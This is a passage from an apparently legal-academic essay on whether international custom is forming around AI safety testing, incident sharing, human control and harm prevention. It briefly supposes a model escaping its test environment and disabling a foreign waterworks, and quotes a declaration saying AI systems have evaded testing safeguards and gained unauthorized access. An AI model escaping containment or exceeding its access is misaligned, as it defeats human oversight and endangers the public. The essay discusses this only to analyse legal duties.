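The disagreement widened in November 2026, when Russia took a draft resolution on AI governance to the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, so well under half of the UN's members supported it. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's own press release, gives 47 abstentions. Kommersant gives 42,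 as does RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), which follows the account of Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov. The UN figure is probably more reliable.

States' explanations of their votes are more informative than the vote totals. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN review of digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Chumakov replied that several states simply didn't want a text that gave priority to developing countries and expressed concern that a few companies and states hold most of the technology.

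None of these speakers is reported to have objected to the draft's sentence on human rights, which copies the wording of resolution 78/265 almost exactly, including the word "must". The 57 votes against the draft are therefore poor evidence against that principle, though they show clearly that states disagree about who should write the rules. The full Assembly is due to vote on the draft in December.

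Britain wants to try a different forum, the G20, which it will chair in 2027. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed that the group adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails for the compact. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

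The G20 has an advantage as a forum for developing custom because both the United States and China belong to it, so a compact could not leave out the states that the rules would affect most. Their membership will also make a compact hard to agree. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), summarising a report by Politico, mentions American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable.

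Three ideas recur in these texts often enough to be candidates for customary law: developers must test powerful models before releasing them, states must share information about serious incidents, and people must keep control of AI.

### Must developers test powerful models before release?

The Call for Control asked companies to develop "transparent safety protocols" that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". A customary rule would have to bind states, so it would need to require every state to make the developers within its reach test their models, and no leader promised to do that. The Paris Declaration came closer by committing its signatories to ensure compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", but a country without such standards would have nothing to enforce.

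The wording also doesn't specify what the tests are for or what result should stop a release. Stanciuc points out that the Paris text contains no shared risk limits, and reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. A court could hardly find that a state had breached a duty to require testing if any test, with any result, would satisfy that duty.

Company promises don't fill this gap, however specific they are, because what companies do is not state practice and doesn't create custom. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including one from China, promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. Those promises go further than anything governments signed that week.

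Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have tested new models before release, which is official conduct, but they did so under voluntary agreements with the companies. Access that depends on a company's consent is weak evidence of a duty to allow it, just as the permission that let Portuguese troops cross India was weak evidence of a duty to let them through.

Statutes are much better evidence, and several jurisdictions now have them.

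| Law | Who it covers | Risks to assess | Link to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, model duties since August 2025 | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Large-scale harm, such as help with weapons or loss of control | Evaluation, including simulated attacks, above all before the model first goes on the market |
| China's interim measures on generative AI, August 2023 | Services offered to the public that could influence opinion | Mainly content that the authorities prohibit | Security assessment and registration with the authorities |
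| South Korea's AI Basic Act, January 2026 | Developers above 10²⁶ training operations | Risks to safety across the system's life | Duty to identify, assess and reduce risks at every stage |
| California's SB 53, January 2026 | Developers above 10²⁶ training operations, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Published safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments at or before release |

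Training operations are the individual calculations a computer performs while building a model, and regulators use their total number as a rough measure of how powerful the model is. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles California's law.

All these laws require a developer to look for dangers in a model and to give the government or the public some account of the results. They converged on this within about three years, but they differ on almost every detail. A developer with a modest chatbot might need an official assessment to launch it in China and none in California. The same developer could satisfy a Chinese regulator by showing that the bot avoids forbidden political subjects, without testing whether it helps people make weapons. California requires developers to publish their own method and follow it, but doesn't prescribe any particular test. The ICJ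 found no ten-mile rule for bays in 1951 because states used different limits, and the AI laws differ even on what should be measured.

American practice is also divided. A component state's acts count as the country's practice, so California's law is evidence of American practice. But in January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 order, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their test results. An order of December 2025 was meant to override differing state laws (Mills, 2026, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*). The International Law Commission would give less weight to such an inconsistent record.

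There is almost no evidence of opinio juris. The EU based its act mainly on its power to harmonise rules within the single market, not on any duty under international law. When Trump revoked the reporting requirement, other governments did not protest that the United States had broken a legal obligation. Some expressed regret at the change in policy, which is how states talk about choices that another state is free to make.

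### Must governments tell each other about serious incidents?

A duty to share information would be easier to turn into law than a duty to test, because it requires a definite act and everyone can tell whether a state has performed it. The treaty that governments adopted in September 1986, five months after Chernobyl, is a good model. It requires states to notify others of nuclear accidents that could affect them.

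The wording on AI falls well short of this. The leaders who signed the Call for Control wanted governments to strengthen "shared reporting of serious safety incidents", but did not specify who would report to whom. The signatories in Paris recognised "the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements" and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", so a government could explore the question and decide against a mechanism without breaking that commitment.

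Domestic law already contains many reporting duties. In California, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. In New York, the limit will be 72 hours. The EU requires reports "without undue delay", and its code of practice for complying companies sets limits of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. China gives network operators as little as one hour to report major cybersecurity incidents, but its rules concern damage to networks and data and would miss many AI model failures. South Korea requires large developers to monitor and respond to safety incidents, but its act sets no comparable fixed deadline.

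All these reports go from a company to its regulator, which may pass them on within the EU or to federal officials in Washington. The proposed customary rule concerns one government informing another, and none of these statutes imposes a general duty to do that. A country could therefore have an excellent domestic reporting system without sharing any reports with other governments.

A state would often want to withhold an incident report, because the report may reveal an unrepaired weakness in a widely used model or the existence of a secret one. Cybersecurity agencies warn foreign colleagues about attacks every day, but they choose what to pass on and to whom. This habitual co-operation between partners who trust each other is useful practice, but none of them appears to think that the law requires them to warn a rival.

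A government probably already has to warn another country if it knows that a dangerous AI system is about to cause serious harm there. In a close parallel, the ICJ ruled in 1949 that Albania should have warned ships about the mines in its waters. In 2001 the International Law Commission also concluded that a state must notify others without delay of an emergency arising from a hazardous activity on its territory. A duty to warn of imminent disaster covers much less than regular incident sharing, which would also have to include near misses, the events engineers learn most from.

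### Must people keep control of AI?

The proposed rule that humans must keep control of AI has the strongest language of the candidates and the least definite meaning. The Call's signatories wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Burnham told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". UNESCO's members had been more careful in 2021, accepting that people may choose to hand over control "in limited contexts", as long as that remains a human decision.

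Read literally, Burnham's sentence would rule out many ordinary activities. Bank software blocks suspicious payments with nobody watching, and several governments license driverless taxis. These uses are lawful, public and increasingly common, so state practice already contradicts any duty to keep a person in charge of each decision. The EU and South Korea require human oversight of some AI systems, but not all. The EU's requirement covers systems its act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or policing, and the amount of oversight depends on the risk. South Korea has a comparable duty for what it calls high-impact AI.

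The leaders seem to have had in mind a more general duty to make sure that no one loses the ability to correct or stop an AI system. Governments might accept that rule more readily, and it resembles the guardrail in Burnham's plan about noticing when AI goes wrong and stepping in. The companies in Paris promised a concrete measure towards it, fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations "within their control", including during training.

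Those three words are a large exception. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can download and run a copy. The developer can't shut down those copies, and a skilled user can remove the safety training. The Paris signatories acknowledged this risk but also wanted to preserve the benefits of publishing weights. China's "Xiong'an Vision" of October 2026 calls for more open-source co-operation, according to Mills, and the United States also encourages open models. A state that lets companies release models this way is not acting as if the law required that somebody always be able to stop them.

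Governments have not claimed that human control is already part of international law. Burnham called it a "core principle" and urged nations to come together behind it, as someone would when proposing a rule. The Call follows its sentence on control with one stating that AI must be developed and used in line with international law. If the leaders had thought that law already included human control, they could have said so there.

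### The duty to prevent harm

A lawyer trying to hold a government to account for dangerous AI today would do better to start with the customary duty to prevent significant harm to other countries than with the declarations. The ICJ reaffirmed that duty in its 2025 climate opinion.

Suppose a company trains a model to find weaknesses in software. During an internal test, the model gets out of its closed environment and reaches the control system of a waterworks in a neighbouring country. The plant stops treating the water, and hundreds of people fall ill.

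The neighbour would have to show that the government itself failed to take proper care, because a private company's acts are not the state's. A court would ask whether officials knew or should have known that such tests were dangerous, whether the law made companies isolate them, whether anyone enforced that law, and whether the government warned its neighbour when it learned of the escape. If the government had done all that a reasonable state in its position would do, it would not be liable, even though people had been hurt.

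The declarations are useful here even if they are not custom themselves. They make it difficult for governments to plead ignorance. In 2023 the governments at Bletchley, including those of the United States and China, accepted that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The Call said in 2026 that capable systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems". The declarations also help to show what reasonable care looks like. If most governments with large AI companies came to require independent testing, a government that required nothing would look careless. Technical standards can help define due diligence in a similar way under the climate opinion.

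The duty also has the advantage of binding the United States and China regardless of what they sign or how they vote on AI resolutions.

It may even support a modest duty to test. By analogy with the environmental impact assessments in *Pulp Mills*, a state might have to ensure that someone assesses a model that plausibly threatens other countries. But the ICJ left the content of those assessments to each state, so any test would again be enough. Also, no court has yet accepted the analogy from a paper mill to a language model.

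The largest gap is in the kinds of harm covered. The International Law Commission limited its 2001 articles on prevention to activities that may cause harm "through their physical consequences". That would include poisoned water but probably not a manipulated election, stolen savings or the loss of a million jobs, which many people worry about at least as much. Britain and the Netherlands also disagree about whether the general duty applies in cyberspace. Most AI reaches other countries through networks, so a court could decide the waterworks case on that question before considering the model.

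Geography also makes a duty of care hard to apply to AI. A river carries pollution from one identifiable country to another, but a company might train a model in one state and run it on servers in a second for a customer in a third. If the weights are public, the model could be running anywhere. Each government would owe care over the part it could influence, which might leave no single government responsible for much. In its climate opinion, the ICJ did not treat having many contributors to a harm as an obstacle, but scientists can estimate how much each country has emitted, and nobody keeps comparable records for AI.

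And the duty concerns other states, so it doesn't protect people harmed by a model in the country where it was made, except insofar as human rights law does.

### Do unenforced promises help or hurt?

Luciano Floridi, the philosopher who directs Yale's Digital Ethics Center, argues that repeating declarations without enforcing them weakens norms. He had earlier described "ethics lobbying," a related abuse in which companies use ethical codes to delay or replace legislation.

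Several of the companies that promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025 missed the deadline, and nothing happened to them. Safety language dominated at Bletchley but took up little of the Paris statement. Governments and companies could reasonably have concluded that they can sign a declaration and then forget it without penalty. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes AI appearing on agendas across forums inside and outside the UN in 2025. A government that dislikes the wording in one forum can therefore look for something milder in another.

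The argument is especially strong for customary law, because states that repeat "should" for seven years build up a record of passing up the chance to write "must". The General Assembly's yearly requests for a ban on nuclear weapons had a similar effect.

Still, enforcement can't be the only test. Many customary rules have no court or police behind them and survive because governments complain when someone breaks them. The AI declarations mainly lack that reaction. Other governments did not accuse the companies or their home states of a breach, which is what one would expect if everyone regarded the promises as optional. Even so, the Call of 2026 is firmer than the Paris statement of 2025, though fewer leaders backed it.

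In other cases, a voluntary text has led to a binding one. The OECD's members adopted a recommendation against bribing foreign officials in 1994 and a treaty against it in 1997. The Seoul promises may be having a similar effect through national law, because California now requires large developers to publish the kind of safety framework that companies had volunteered, and to follow it. Unlike the companies' promises, the statute counts as evidence of custom.

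The clearest example of declarations on AI turning into law is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted it in May 2024 after negotiations that also included the United States, Canada and Japan. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it on the day it opened for signature that September. Its definition of an AI system is nearly the same as the OECD's, and many of its principles had already appeared in the OECD and UNESCO texts.

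Parts of the treaty come close to the candidate rules. Its parties must have measures for identifying and managing risks, which should include, "where appropriate", testing AI systems before their first use and after significant changes. They must also exchange relevant information about AI that could seriously affect human rights, and ensure oversight suited to the context. These legal duties were at most recommendations five years earlier.

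These duties are soft, though. The words "where appropriate" leave much of the decision about testing to each government, and a party may apply the convention's rules directly to private companies or deal with those companies by other measures. The convention does not cover national defence. States that sign take on the full obligations only when they ratify. The United States signed under the Biden administration, and the Trump administration has shown no enthusiasm for international rules on AI.

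The convention can also contribute little to customary law, because its parties will be following a treaty. The evidence would be stronger if countries outside it, such as China or India, began to require the same tests and gave international law as the reason.
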